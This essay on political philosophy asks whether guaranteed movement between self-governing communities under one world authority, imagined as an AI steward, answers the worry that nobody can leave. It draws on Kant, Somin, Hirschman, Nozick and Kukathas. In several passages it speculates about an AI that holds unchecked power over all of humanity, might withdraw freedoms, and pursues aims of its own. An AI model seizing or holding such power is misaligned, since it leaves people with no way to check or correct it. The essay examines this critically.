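# Guaranteed internal exit and pluralism under a single AI steward

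## The objection that no one can leave a single world authority

Several writers have imagined a world of many self-governing communities under one authority that keeps the peace and guarantees everyone's freedom to move between them. Suppose that authority is an AI, and a woman who grew up in a strict religious farming community decides at twenty to leave. The elders may disapprove, but the AI would stop them from keeping her there. She can move to a trading city or a commune, or start a new community with friends, and if that goes badly she can move again. But she cannot move anywhere outside the AI's authority, because it governs the whole world.

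The AI is the *steward*, meaning the single highest authority, human or artificial, that protects the communities and enforces their common rules. A *community* is a group or territory that governs itself under the steward, with its own laws and terms of membership. The *common rules* apply to every community and include bans on attacking others and on holding people against their will. *Internal exit* is moving from one community to another or founding a new one. *External exit* is leaving the steward's reach altogether, which the woman cannot do even though she has plenty of internal exit.

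The American philosopher Robert Nozick worked out a version of this picture in 1974. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, the bloggers Curtis Yarvin and Scott Alexander and the physicist Max Tegmark have since described others. They disagree about how much power the top authority should have, and Yarvin wants no top authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls any world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes a much older, related idea from Dante, who wanted one monarch over the whole earth to keep the kings content within their borders and at peace with each other. Dante thought this monarch would not take what the kings had, because he would already possess everything and so would want nothing more.

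### Kant's soulless despotism

The best-known warning against a single world authority comes from Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant wrote that the law of nations presupposes separate neighbouring states, and that such states live in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, unless a federation restrains them. He still preferred that condition to one power outgrowing the rest and absorbing them into a "universal monarchy". He argued that laws lose force as a government's borders widen, and that a "soulless despotism, after having eliminated the seeds of good, ultimately declines into anarchy". He called this despotism the graveyard of freedom and said it produces peace by weakening everyone's energies, whereas separate states could in time reach peace through lively competition.

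Kant does not mention leaving in the passage. His stated complaint is about size, which may be the weakest part of his argument when applied to an AI steward, since a system that can watch and act everywhere at once need not lose control with distance. He did not oppose political unity as such. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, a world republic of free and equal citizens remained his ultimate ideal. Scholars dispute what he was rejecting. Pauline Kleingeld takes his target to be the violent creation of a world state, and Arthur Ripstein takes it to be colonialism. Bo Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, answers that civil societies usually began in violence, by Kant's own account, so a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic. On Fang's reading, the finished world state is dangerous however it came about, partly because it has no competitors.

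### The objection in steps

Modern critics put exit at the centre. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, is no friend of borders. He favours free trade and a strong presumption for open immigration, and he opposes a world state for the same reason he favours migration: people escape bad governments by moving away from them. If a world government turns oppressive or corrupt, he writes, "there will be nowhere else to go". Set out in full, the no-exit objection runs like this:

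1. People who can leave an authority's reach have a protection against it that the authority does not control.
2. Under a single world authority, nobody can leave its reach.
3. No safeguard inside the authority's reach gives people the same protection, because the authority can weaken or remove any safeguard it controls.
4. An authority over everyone is objectionable if its subjects have no protection against it that it does not control.
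5. Therefore a single world authority is objectionable.

The first premise needs qualifying, because states can and do shut people in. East Germany lost so many citizens to the West in the 1950s that it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and after that most East Germans had very little external exit. But East Germany could not abolish West Germany. Some people still got across, and the rest could still compare their own government with a neighbour's. So the existence of other states protects people as much as permission to leave does.

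Defenders of a world authority usually dispute premise 3. They argue that a federal constitution could limit the central government's power. Somin replies that central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have all grown at the expense of their member states, and that constitutional limits tend to give way in a crisis. This evidence comes from human federations and does not prove that no safeguard could hold. An AI steward might allow kinds of safeguard that no human government has had.

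Premise 4 is a limited value judgement, because something can be objectionable without being worse than every alternative. Someone who believes that humanity will destroy itself without a steward can therefore accept the whole argument and still want one.

### A prediction and a complaint about status

The objection that no one can leave a single world authority can mean two things, and people who argue about world government often switch between them. The first is a prediction that an authority is more likely to abuse its subjects, and to do so for longer, when they have nowhere else to go. The second is a complaint about status, that people who cannot leave are at the authority's mercy, which is bad for them even if it behaves well.

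Kant supplied a mechanism for the first half of the prediction, though in other essays. He argued that a ruler who may have to fight his neighbours needs wealth, which depends on enterprise and therefore on freedom, so the danger of war moderates despotism. Fang infers that rulers of a world state, with no neighbours to fear, lose that reason to leave their subjects free. Fang adds that citizens lose interest in public affairs conducted so far from their own lives, and doubts that technology will solve this, since rulers have more reason and more resources to exploit it than individuals do. The restraint Kant described looks weaker still under an AI steward, because kings in his day needed merchants and taxpayers even in peacetime, while an AI that runs its own machines might not need productive human subjects at all.

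Somin supports the claim about duration with two cases from the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer and richer countries helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A worldwide tyranny would face neither threat. Somin also borrows a point from the economist Bryan Caplan, that future technology might lengthen rulers' lives and let them screen their successors for loyalty, which would remove another way tyrannies have ended. An AI steward has no natural lifespan, so it would not need the life-extending technology.

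If a democratic world government has a 1 percent chance of falling to dictatorship in any year, as Somin supposes, the chance that it falls within a century is about 63 percent. Somin gives the figure as 37 percent, which is the chance that it survives (0.99 to the 100th power).

That sum would apply equally to any single country, so it cannot by itself show what is special about a world authority. A world authority differs in two ways. Independent countries rarely all fall into despotism at once, whereas a world authority would take everyone with it. Recovery is also harder. If *f* is the yearly chance of falling into despotism and *r* is the yearly chance of getting out again, then over the long run a government spends a share *f*/(*f* + *r*) of its time as a despotism. To use invented figures, if *f* is 1 percent and *r* is 2 percent, the share is one third. If *f* stays the same but *r*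 drops to 0.1 percent, because no outside rival remains to topple or embarrass the regime, the share rises to 91 percent. The prediction therefore holds even if a world authority starts out no worse than an ordinary government, as long as it is less likely to recover.

Somin puts the chance that a world government would lead to global totalitarianism within a century or two at "far less than 50 percent", which he acknowledges is a guess. He rests his case on how terrible that outcome would be. His estimate concerns human politicians, and good evidence that a particular AI steward had stable and decent aims would lower it, perhaps by a lot.

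The same evidence would not answer the complaint about status. Suppose the steward keeps every gate open throughout the woman's life, and she moves four times without being stopped. On every day of that life, the steward could still have closed the gates, leaving her with nowhere to run and nobody to call. Fang quotes a closely fitting passage from Kant's essay *On the Common Saying*. It describes a paternal government whose subjects, like children, must depend on the ruler to judge how they should be happy and on his kindness to want them to be happy. Kant does not suppose that this ruler is cruel, but he still calls the arrangement the greatest despotism thinkable, because the subjects have no rights at all. Republican political theorists use the word "domination" for being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not that power is used.

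### Exit, voice and the need for a rival

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard explanation of why leaving can protect people, including those who stay. People unhappy with a firm or an organisation can complain in the hope of improving it, which he called voice, or take their business elsewhere, which he called exit. His 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is mostly about firms and similar organisations, while *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978) covers governments.

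The idea that exit disciplines rulers is old. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper instrument that let merchants move their wealth abroad without a trace. He thought princes who could no longer seize that wealth would have to govern more wisely. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot predicted that the refuge America offered to the oppressed would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened". Hirschman remarks that Turgot treats the state like a firm that improves because its customers are leaving.

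Exit puts a government under pressure but doesn't determine how it responds. Sometimes the government tries to give people reasons to stay. Between 1956 and 1961, about 15 in every thousand people left Ireland each year, mostly for Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the country adopted, without opposition, a national economic plan meant to keep people from leaving. Departures dropped considerably in the 1960s, though Hirschman leaves open how much of the drop was due to the plan and how much to Britain's own economic troubles. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall to stop it.

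Exit can also weaken voice. Many socialists and reformers emigrated from Europe in the nineteenth century, and one study of Italy before the First World War found that the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. Conversely, Hirschman suggests that owners of capital in the largest countries feel they have nowhere else to go, so they put their effort into influencing opinion and policy, and accept reforms they might otherwise have fled. A defender of a world authority can therefore argue that people who cannot leave will complain more loudly, and perhaps more effectively.

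Voice may help, but only if those in power have to listen. Somin grants that voters could remove a democratic world government, but doubts that it would stay democratic. An AI steward might never hold elections. The anarchist writer Kevin Carson argues in *Exit and Voice* that some things, such as a workplace or a public utility, must run on a single policy, and that people with no say in that policy can only submit or leave. A steward's common rules are the extreme case, because they set one policy for everyone and no one can leave.

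Exit puts pressure on an organisation only if the organisation loses something when people leave, and for that they must go to somebody else. A shopper who switches from one brand of soap to another puts pressure on the first brand's managers, but if one company owns both brands, the switch puts no pressure on that company. When the woman leaves the farming community for the city, the farm loses a worker, and the elders may reconsider their rules. The steward governs both places, so it loses no subjects and her move puts no pressure on it.

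### The reply, and four questions to put to it

People who favour a single steward overseeing many communities can reply that external exit was valuable only because it gave people refuge from local oppressors, a choice of ways to live, some leverage over whoever ran their daily lives, and the sight of other places doing things differently. A world of many communities with guaranteed movement between them provides all of these. They can add that if the steward does little beyond keeping the peace and protecting freedom of movement, people have nothing left to flee from.

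The reply is stronger because external exit is so limited today. Most people who want to change countries cannot, because the countries they would choose will not admit them. Hirschman observes that people's ability to vote with their feet is very unequal because their income and wealth differ. Even Somin concedes that a world government might widen people's choices by removing barriers to migration. Someone with no visa and no savings could reasonably prefer having a thousand communities to choose from under one steward to living in a world of two hundred sovereign states, none of which will admit her.

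The design also answers a separate worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to Michael Walzer, that a world government would homogenize human cultures. Many communities with their own laws could preserve cultural variety. But that alone does not meet the no-exit objection, because a single authority can still govern a very diverse world.

The steward also provides the freedom to move. A *revocable right* is one that its guarantor can withdraw, whether or not it ever does. Somin notes that many existing governments tolerate or enforce barriers to movement within their borders, and that a world government might do the same. If internal exit is revocable, the woman could lose it when the steward turned bad, which is when she would need it most.

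So the reply may succeed for one arrangement and fail for another, depending on how the arrangement is built. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who holds final power? The office with the grandest title may not be the one whose decision stands when the others object.
2. What does that holder guarantee? A right to walk out of the gate is worth less without the fare, or without a community willing to let the traveller in.
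3. What can nobody leave? There may be nothing in this category, or only a few common rules, or the steward's entire discretion.
4. What would stop the holder from withdrawing the guarantee? Candidates include a rival power, a court with force behind it, the holder's own interests, and some technical lock. Dante's answer was that a ruler who owns everything has nothing left to want, which leaves his subjects relying on the ruler's appetites.

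## Nozick's framework for utopia

The oldest of these proposals comes in Part III, the last part of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick first argues that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, limited to protecting people against violence, theft and fraud and enforcing their contracts. He concedes that such a state seems "pale and feeble" beside the hopes of utopian writers, and wonders whether anyone would man the barricades for it (p. 297). In Part III he tries to make it inspiring by arguing that it lets people with incompatible ideals each try to live by their own. He keeps this argument separate from his theory of individual rights (pp. 309, 333), so that someone who rejects the theory might still accept the utopia.

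### Worlds that anyone may leave

A utopia ought to be the best of all possible worlds, but the best world for you is unlikely to be the best for me (p. 298). Nozick handles this difficulty with a thought experiment (p. 299):

1. You imagine a world and come to live in it. You choose the other inhabitants, who may be people who have never existed.
2. Every rational inhabitant now has the power you had. Each may stay, or imagine another world and move there.
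3. Your world carries on without those who leave. You may abandon it too.
4. The people in the new worlds have the same power, so the process repeats.

The process may go on forever, or it may produce some worlds that everyone chooses to stay in. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. The belief that it would last matters because a world that everyone would soon leave is not a real alternative. Nozick calls a world that all its inhabitants may leave an "association", and one that stops some of them from leaving an "east-berlin".

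Some worlds cannot be stable. Suppose you make yourself absolute monarch over nine subjects who produce 10 units each, and you take half, leaving each with 5. The nine can imagine the same world without you, in which each keeps 10, so they leave. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all do better on their own (p. 300). Nozick relates this condition to what economists call the core of an economy, meaning the ways of dividing goods that no group could improve on for all its members by withdrawing and using only what it owns.

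Nozick does not let you describe the people in your imagined world so that it follows, by logic or by any causal law you know of, that they most want to live there or to obey someone like you (pp. 302–304). Without this rule, you could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be your slaves and so would never leave. Exit therefore protects people in the model only because nobody may shape their wants beforehand. A real authority that could shape its subjects' wants would not need to prevent them from leaving.

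Nozick does not prove that any stable world exists, and he describes a case in which none would (pp. 305–306). In this case, a community produces benefits equal to the square of its membership, and the members share them equally. Ten people produce 100 and get 10 each, while twenty produce 400 and get 20 each, so everyone always wants to move somewhere larger.

### How bidding sets a member's share

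In the model, the right to leave also improves what people get if they stay. When the other inhabitants of your world consider leaving to live together without you, they weigh whether they are better off with you or without you, just as an existing group does when deciding whether to admit you (p. 301). Nozick concludes that no group will admit you if you take more from it than you give. But if a group offers you much less than it would gain from you, another group can offer you more.

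Suppose that the young woman who leaves the farming community would add 12 units to the output of any of several communities, and would produce 3 living alone. One community offers her 5, which would leave it 7 better off. A second offers 8, which would leave it 4 better off, and a third offers 11. The bidding stops just short of 12, because a community that gave her 12 would gain nothing by admitting her. Competition between the communities gets her nearly everything she contributes, although none of them set out to be generous.

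If there is only one community, her only alternative to its offer is to live alone and produce 3 units. She is better off accepting any offer above 3, so the community can push its offer down towards 3 and keep almost 9 of the 12 units she adds. She might hold out for more, and a community that badly needed her might give in, but no competitor forces it to. She has the same right to refuse in both cases, and only the number of bidders differs. Competition for members constrains the communities but not the authority above them, which has no rival.

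In Nozick's model, communities cannot collude to keep their offers to members low, because anyone can imagine another community that has not joined the agreement (p. 302). Real people cannot create a community by imagining one, so real communities could collude in this way.

People want more from a community than money and goods. Nozick points out that a community may give someone a thing she values more than the other members lose by giving it, such as a place in their social life (p. 306). If one community pays her 11, and another pays 9 but offers company that she values at 5, she will choose the second. People may also agree unanimously on a different principle, such as equal shares, and anyone who dislikes it can move to a world that uses another (p. 304).

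Nozick calls the whole argument intuitive and warns that the economists' theorems do not carry over directly to his more complicated model (pp. 301–302). The result is also harsh for people who contribute little or need a lot of care. Someone who would add 1 unit to any community gets offers of about 1, and someone who needs more care than he can repay may get no offers. Others can give him part of their shares or form a community that shares on another basis, but he has no claim on them under the model.

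### From imagined worlds to real communities

The model's real-world counterpart is a society with many kinds of community, which people may leave when they wish and enter if the members accept them (p. 307). This arrangement, which Nozick calls the framework, gives people a right to leave their community but no right to enter any particular other one.

Nozick lists four ways in which real life differs from the model (pp. 307–308). First, we cannot create the people we would like to live with, so someone may find too few candidates for the community she wants and have to settle for the one closest to her values. Second, real communities quarrel with each other and may need to defend themselves, while in the model one association affects another only by drawing away its members. Third, finding out about other communities and travelling to them takes time and money. Fourth, some communities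 may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to prevent them from leaving.

Information and travel costs weaken people's bargaining position even if they never move. If other communities would pay the woman 12 but moving would cost her 4, her present community can keep her by paying little more than 8. If it also keeps her from learning that the others exist, it can cut her pay back towards 3.

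These differences explain why the framework needs a steward. In the model, nobody has to protect people's ability to leave, because anyone can leave by imagining somewhere else. In reality, some people will want to stop others from leaving, and Nozick says this raises the problem of enforcing freedom of movement.

Nozick doesn't assume that the best real society is the one closest to the model. He says a society that nearly matches it may be worse than one that differs greatly (p. 308). For instance, if people are free to leave a poor community but travel is still expensive, its richest members might leave while the rest are stuck there. He says his arguments support the framework but don't establish it.

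### Filters, designs and three kinds of utopian

Nozick's simplest reason for wanting many communities is that people differ. He lists Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses, Emma Goldman and about three dozen others, and asks what single society would be best for all of them (pp. 310–311). Even people who share values weigh them differently, and no society can realise every good thing at once (p. 312).

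He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that one kind of society is best for everybody, and asks how anyone could find out what it is. One method is a "design device", in which people work out the best society and then build everything on that plan. The other is a "filter device", which begins with many candidates and eliminates the bad ones (pp. 313–314). A filter requires less knowledge, because its makers need only recognise some failures, not know beforehand what success looks like. Nozick invites readers to picture cavemen planning the best possible society for all time, and asks whether the reasons for smiling at them also apply to us.

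Under the framework, people filter communities by trying them out and leaving or altering the ones they dislike. Some communities empty, some split, and others flourish and are imitated (p. 316). Nozick expects people to become choosier as their communities improve, and ideas for new communities to improve as well. People also keep records, so they can retry a rejected idea when conditions change, whereas a mutation lost in biological evolution is not easily recovered (p. 317).

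The filter detects only the faults that drive people away. A community that demands worthwhile sacrifices may lose members, and one that hides the alternatives may keep its members. The filter also applies only to communities, not to the authority above them. Nozick does suggest in a footnote that different sections of a country might try slightly different frameworks and learn from each other, but he adds that some common framework would remain across all of them (p. 331).

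He also recommends the framework as common ground for people who disagree about the ideal society (pp. 318–320). An existential utopian wants a particular kind of community to exist for whoever chooses it, and can support the framework wholeheartedly. A missionary utopian hopes to persuade everyone to join but will not force them, and can also support the framework, though he will not much admire the variety it permits. An imperialistic utopian is willing to force everyone into one pattern, and will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with him.

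Nozick gives the imperialist a serious argument. If people are too corrupt to choose the best way of life, and nothing can cure them while they remain free, then somebody must impose it on them for ever (p. 319). He replies that those who would impose it are obviously fallible too, so few people will trust them with dictatorial power. He adds, following Tocqueville, that people develop the virtues of free people only by being free (pp. 327–328). Much of the objection about fallibility would not apply to an AI steward that judged better than its subjects. Tocqueville's point still would, because people do not learn to run their own lives by having a wiser agent run them.

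### What the central authority does

Nozick's steward is a body he calls a central authority or protective association, and he describes its work in about two pages (pp. 329–331). Its main job is to enforce the framework, for example by preventing communities from invading others or seizing their people or assets. It also settles conflicts between communities that they cannot settle peacefully themselves, and enforces each individual's right to leave a community. Nozick declines to say what form the authority should take, and wants to leave room for later improvements.

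Nozick's framework relies heavily on the right to leave, because communities may restrict their members in ways that the central authority may not. They can limit which books circulate, regulate sexual behaviour, or require equal sharing with no opting out (pp. 320–321). Nozick acknowledges that enforcing the right to leave will be hard (p. 330). A member may have promised to use her training in the community that paid for it. She may have family obligations there, or may have committed an offence for which the community wants to punish her. It is also unclear what property she may take with her. He says the principles for settling these questions will be complicated and does not supply them.

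Nozick also recognizes that a community can change around people who were happy when they joined. "If you don't like it here, leave" is a weak answer to someone whose friends and life's work are there. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought America's existence made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate (p. 324). As a remedy, he suggests that people can insist, when they join, on a contract that compensates them if the community departs from an agreed structure. They can then spend the compensation on leaving. That may work for an adult when several communities are competing for her, but someone born in the community made no such contract before she grew up there.

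Nozick says that somebody must ensure children "are informed of the range of alternatives in the world" (p. 330). But their home community may think it important that they not learn of a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. Nozick gives no rule for deciding between the child's need to know and the community's wish to prevent it. Mark Friedman treats this gap as an obvious objection in *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* (Natural Rights Libertarian). Parents in isolated communities might neglect their children's education so badly that the children could not function anywhere else. Information alone would not solve this problem, since a child could know that the trading city exists and still be unable to earn a living there.

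Nozick also asks how people can ensure that the authority "does, and does only, what it is supposed to do" (p. 329). He calls the problem difficult and important but leaves it aside, saying he has "nothing special to add to the standard literature" on federations, decentralised power, and checks and balances (p. 330). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never developed the book's views further or responded to its many critics.

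A partial answer comes earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in a discussion of wealth and political power (p. 272). Nozick argues that rich people try to control governments because governments can enrich some people at the expense of others. A minimal state has no authority to hand out such benefits, so it is the least attractive target for a takeover, especially if its citizens are reasonably alert. This gives people less reason to bribe a minister for a subsidy, but it does less to deter someone who wants to use the state's force for new purposes. An authority able to stop any community from attacking another must have a great deal of force, and whoever captured it would not have to respect the old limits. The argument is also about people who want to seize the office, so it gives no protection against an AI steward that already holds it and has its own aims.

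Nozick suggests a tougher test in a footnote on choosing institutions. He mentions the principle of designing them so that "bad men at their head can do little harm", and says that planning for the best possible outcome would be silly (p. 298). He never works out how much harm a bad central authority could do to the communities in his framework.

### Contracting away the right to leave

Nozick asks whether people could replace the framework with a system that forcibly excludes some ways of life. He answers that "the framework should be fixed as voluntary" (p. 331), and this is its only fixed feature. Yet he also believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he notes that other writers disagree. The same system would let a person commit permanently never to do so. Nozick's principle is that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for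 them.

Internal exit is therefore a right that its holder can sign away. Suppose the woman in the farming community had agreed at eighteen to stay for life, but wanted to leave at twenty. The elders would have a contract, and because the minimal state's tasks include enforcing contracts, the authority that ought to protect her exit might have to help them keep her there. The philosopher Ralf Bader concludes in *The framework for utopia* that, on Nozick's moral theory, others may force her to stay while the agreement lasts, and that doing so would not even count as coercion.

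A defender could reply that banning such contracts would also limit freedom. A monastery may want to offer vows that bind for life, and some people may want to take them because they are binding. That is a reasonable case for letting people give up their right to leave, but doing so makes the guarantee weaker than a common rule against holding anyone against her will.

Nozick says that if every individual contracted out of the framework, it would cease to operate until the next generation came of age (p. 331). Parents cannot contract out for their children, so each new adult would have the right to leave. But that right would be of little use to young people who had never learned they had it, and Nozick leaves open how to make sure they learn of it.

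### Is the framework the minimal state?

Nozick says that his framework "is equivalent to the minimal state" (p. 333). Bader finds the most promising argument for this claim in the idea of common ground. A state with further functions will restrict what communities can be like, and it might exclude one that somebody thinks is the best place to live. The minimal state is therefore the most extensive state compatible with every vision of a good community. If nobody wants any of the communities that a larger state forbids, its extra restrictions have no effect.

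Even the imperialists may run their own community on their own principles, and the framework stops them only from forcing those principles on others. Bader explains that their wish to control other people does not count equally because preferences about how everyone else should live conflict and cannot all be satisfied, whereas a society could in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about the community they themselves live in.

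So far the argument shows only that the state should be no larger than minimal. Bader points out that it leaves open whether a smaller state, or none, would do as well. It also lacks an account of property, although the authority is meant to protect each community's assets. Worse, its only test of a society is whether everyone now alive lives in the community they would choose. A ruler could meet that test by killing the discontented or brainwashing them until they were content. Nozick's theory of rights forbids both, but he meant this argument to work without that theory.

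Nozick's argument from utopia conflicts with his argument from rights over contracts. The first implies that a person whose preferences have changed must be free to move, whatever she signed, while the second implies that she must keep her agreement. Bader concludes that the utopia chapter works best as extra support for a minimal state already justified on other grounds. A state that forces someone to return because she signed for life is different from one that lets her leave, so Nozick cannot use both arguments to justify the same state.

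High moving costs are a further problem, because staying in a community shows that people are content only if they could leave cheaply and without coercion. Bader notes that discontented people may stay because moving costs too much, because they fail to coordinate with others who would gladly leave with them, because they lack the willpower, or because they wrongly believe that a better community would fall apart. A state that did more than the minimum might help, for instance by reducing the cost of moving, but whether it would is a factual question whose answer may differ from place to place.

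Anyone who defends the minimal state because it gets people closer to their ideals also has to accept awkward trade-offs. If a community would collapse without one unhappy member, forcing him to stay might let more people live where they want. Bader notes that this reasoning cannot support an absolute right to leave. In a 2026 essay for the magazine *Le Regard Libre*, Bader advises liberals to fight for what the framework allows, not for the framework itself.

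Bader also responds to M. Fowler's complaint that the minimal state forces its own ideals on communities. He accepts that people choose their community but not the authority over all the communities, and that any such authority imposes itself on those who would prefer another. But he says the minimal state is special because its ideals are compatible with everyone's preferences about their own community. This answers people who dislike the common rules, but not those who accept the rules and fear the authority that enforces them.

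That fear is central to Kukathas's *E pluribus plurum* (2011). Kukathas, who has his own theory of a society of many associations, denies that the framework and the minimal state are the same thing. Friedman quotes and explains Kukathas's reasons in Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*. Kukathas traces the mistake to Nozick's rejection of anarchy, and thinks that people could achieve this utopia only outside a state. Any state must collect taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little surplus. For example, a monastery that produces 100 and needs 95 to survive cannot pay a tax of 10.

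Kukathas also argues that a state which guarantees exit must decide how easy to make it. If it only gives people a legal right to leave, those without money or skills stay. If it also pays fares and inspects schools, it needs more taxes and begins to shape the communities it was meant to leave alone. Bader thinks the difficulty of leaving may justify a larger state, while Kukathas sees the power to manage exit as a danger. Either way, the minimal state needs a policy on how easy leaving should be, and Nozick's framework does not provide one.

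Kukathas's broadest charge is that a state is never merely a framework. It offers its own way of life, and unlike a community it has the power to tax people and rearrange society in its own interests. In Natural Rights Libertarian, Friedman replies that this is true of actual states but irrelevant, because Nozick was describing an ideal. Nozick argued that the minimal state would be legitimate because it could arise from a condition without government through steps that violated nobody's rights. People would hire agencies to protect them, and one agency would come to dominate and become a minimal state. Friedman says the bad behavior of actual states doesn't refute this ideal, just as people's injustice doesn't refute the command to pursue justice.

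The reply preserves Nozick's definition but gives little assurance against abuse. If a state counts as minimal only while it does nothing but enforce the framework, then a minimal state can never abuse its position, because any abuse would mean it was no longer minimal. People living under it would still want to know what keeps it minimal. A legitimate origin does not guarantee that it will stay so, since an agency that won its customers fairly can mistreat them once it has no competitors.

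Other replies to Kukathas are stronger. Communities without a state would still have to pay for their own defence, so taxes count against the minimal state only where they exceed what protection would have cost anyway. Friedman adds in Natural Rights Libertarian that he knows of no territory with an orderly, rights-respecting anarchy today, and that existing anarchies are violent. The woman in the farming community would also have reason to hesitate about living without a state, because although no central authority could turn against her, none would be responsible for stopping the elders from keeping her there.

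## Kukathas's liberal archipelago

Kukathas set out an alternative to Nozick's framework in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Like Nozick, he wants people with incompatible ideals to live by them in separate associations, but he puts no central authority above those associations. His argument starts from conscience, meaning a person's sense of how she ought to act.

Kukathas calls conscience the most important source of human motivation. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) takes him to mean that people think conscience should guide them, not that it always overrides fear or appetite. He infers that nobody should force a person to live in a way her conscience forbids, even if her conscience is mistaken. The reviewer thinks this inference is vulnerable because, if Aquinas was right that someone who follows a mistaken conscience may still do wrong, it is unclear why others must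 always respect that conscience.

Freedom of association follows because few people can live by their beliefs without others. Someone who thinks all goods should be common property needs people who will share theirs. Associations make rules, some of them harsh, and outsiders who strike down a harsh rule override the consciences of the members who believe in it. Kukathas protects the conscience of a dissenting member by letting her leave. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) quotes him as calling this right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right". Any other right either derives from it or is up to the community to grant. Kukathas also describes it as a "no-right" of authorities, because no association has a right to make people join or stay.

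A community's authority therefore rests on its members' willingness to stay. In the lecture *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, Kukathas (2001) argues that if members put up with a practice, it has "a certain minimal legitimacy", so outsiders should be very slow to use force against it, though they may still criticise it. He gives communities no other protection. They get no subsidy for a dying language and no exemption from the law on cultural grounds, and a community that loses its members' loyalty withers.

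Kukathas does not require members to have thought about their way of life. Policy's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003) recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his village but has friends, a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, Kukathas's main opponent, thinks liberals must protect people's freedom to question and revise their beliefs. Kukathas suggests that the fisherman may have more interest in avoiding such questions.

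### Islands with nobody over them

In *Plato and Hobbes*, a talk for the website Big Think, Kukathas explains where the image of the archipelago came from. Plato compared society to a ship whose passengers must trust the captain because they cannot get off. Hobbes compared it to a giant body made up of all its members. Kukathas dislikes both pictures because they assume a closed society, while real people cross borders and the borders themselves move. By his count, Europe had some 700 principalities five hundred years ago and 20 states in 1900, and it has about 55 now. He prefers to picture society as a group of islands that rise and sink while people travel between them.

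The name is also a response to Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, about the Soviet labour camps. Kukathas mentions that the prisoners could not leave and that the authorities ruled the camps from above, neither of which is true of his own archipelago. A world of communities under an AI steward would share only the freedom to move with Kukathas's archipelago, because the steward would rule every island from above.

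Oxford University Press, his publisher, describes the result as an archipelago of "competing and overlapping jurisdictions" with no hierarchy of superior and subordinate authorities. A woman might belong to a church, a farming cooperative and a town, each with some claim to direct her, and no higher body would settle their disagreements. Kukathas treats the state as one more association, which lasts as long as its members are willing to continue it, and he does not call for its abolition. *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago* (2005) quotes his view that political communities are a "conventional settlement", which people should respect only so far as changing it risks producing something worse.

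What this state may do is less clear. In earlier work, Kukathas ruled out slavery, physical coercion, and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But he has since accepted that genital mutilation, ritual scarring and the physical oppression of women could go on in the liberal order he proposes. He finds this troubling, but prefers it to a state that decides what is morally right for people who disagree about ethics.

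His reason is that he distrusts central power, as he explains most fully in his exchange with the feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin. Okin argued that when a minority's customs harm its women, the state should change those customs through education and, where necessary, punishment. Kukathas grants that powerful men dominate many communities and that families bully daughters into marriages, but he doubts that a greater power would help, because the people who capture power in a community are also well placed to capture it at the centre. If others hold the centre, they may have more in common with the local elites than with anyone else. He adds that there is no point in assuming the central power is benign, since one could as easily assume that the communities are.

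Much of this applies to an AI steward. Village elders might find an AI harder to capture than a ministry, and an AI need not share their class interests. The point about stipulation is harder to answer. A design that works only because the steward is good has to be compared with communities whose elders are also good, where the woman from the first example would not need a steward. The steward's defenders would need evidence that it is more trustworthy than the elders, and Kukathas would still ask what happens if the defenders are wrong.

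### Who opens a locked gate?

Kukathas puts no central authority over the islands, so the no-exit objection does not apply to his archipelago. But if the elders of the farming community lock the gate, there is also no central authority to open it, as there would be under Nozick's proposal.

Kukathas (2009) took up the difficulty himself in *Two constructions of libertarianism*, which compares two imaginary societies that both forbid aggression against people and their property.

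In the Federation of Liberty, the ban applies to outsiders as well as the community. They may not attack a community that has not attacked them, even if it holds people captive. They may broadcast messages about freedom, but may not stop the elders from jamming the signal. The elders have no right to keep anyone, so if the woman climbs the fence and reaches the trading city, the city may shelter her and owes the elders nothing. She may also appoint an agent to rescue her, since he would be acting in her defence. But an agent who only suspects that the elders are holding people may not force his way in to ask them. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* concludes that, under these rules, a community could keep slaves and the Federation could in theory contain nobody who accepted its principles.

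In the Union of Liberty, the ban protects every individual, inside or outside a community. People may give up particular liberties only if they agree to, and the Union closes communities that lack their members' consent. Kukathas suggests that it might have to close the communities of the Hutterites, communal Anabaptist farmers in North America, because they deny members property and free movement and do not tell them that they may reject membership. The Union also has to decide what counts as consent and at what age a child can give it. Two authorities might decide such questions differently, so he concludes that the Union can have only one authority, with a single official understanding of liberty.

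Kukathas sees no third construction and judges the Federation "arguably preferable". In *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'*, Lester denies that the Federation is libertarian and that a monopoly of law is inevitable. Defenders of anarchy usually propose competing protection agencies instead of a monopoly. One of these agencies might free the woman without ruling anyone else, but it would have to learn that she wanted help, and the elders might hire an agency of their own.

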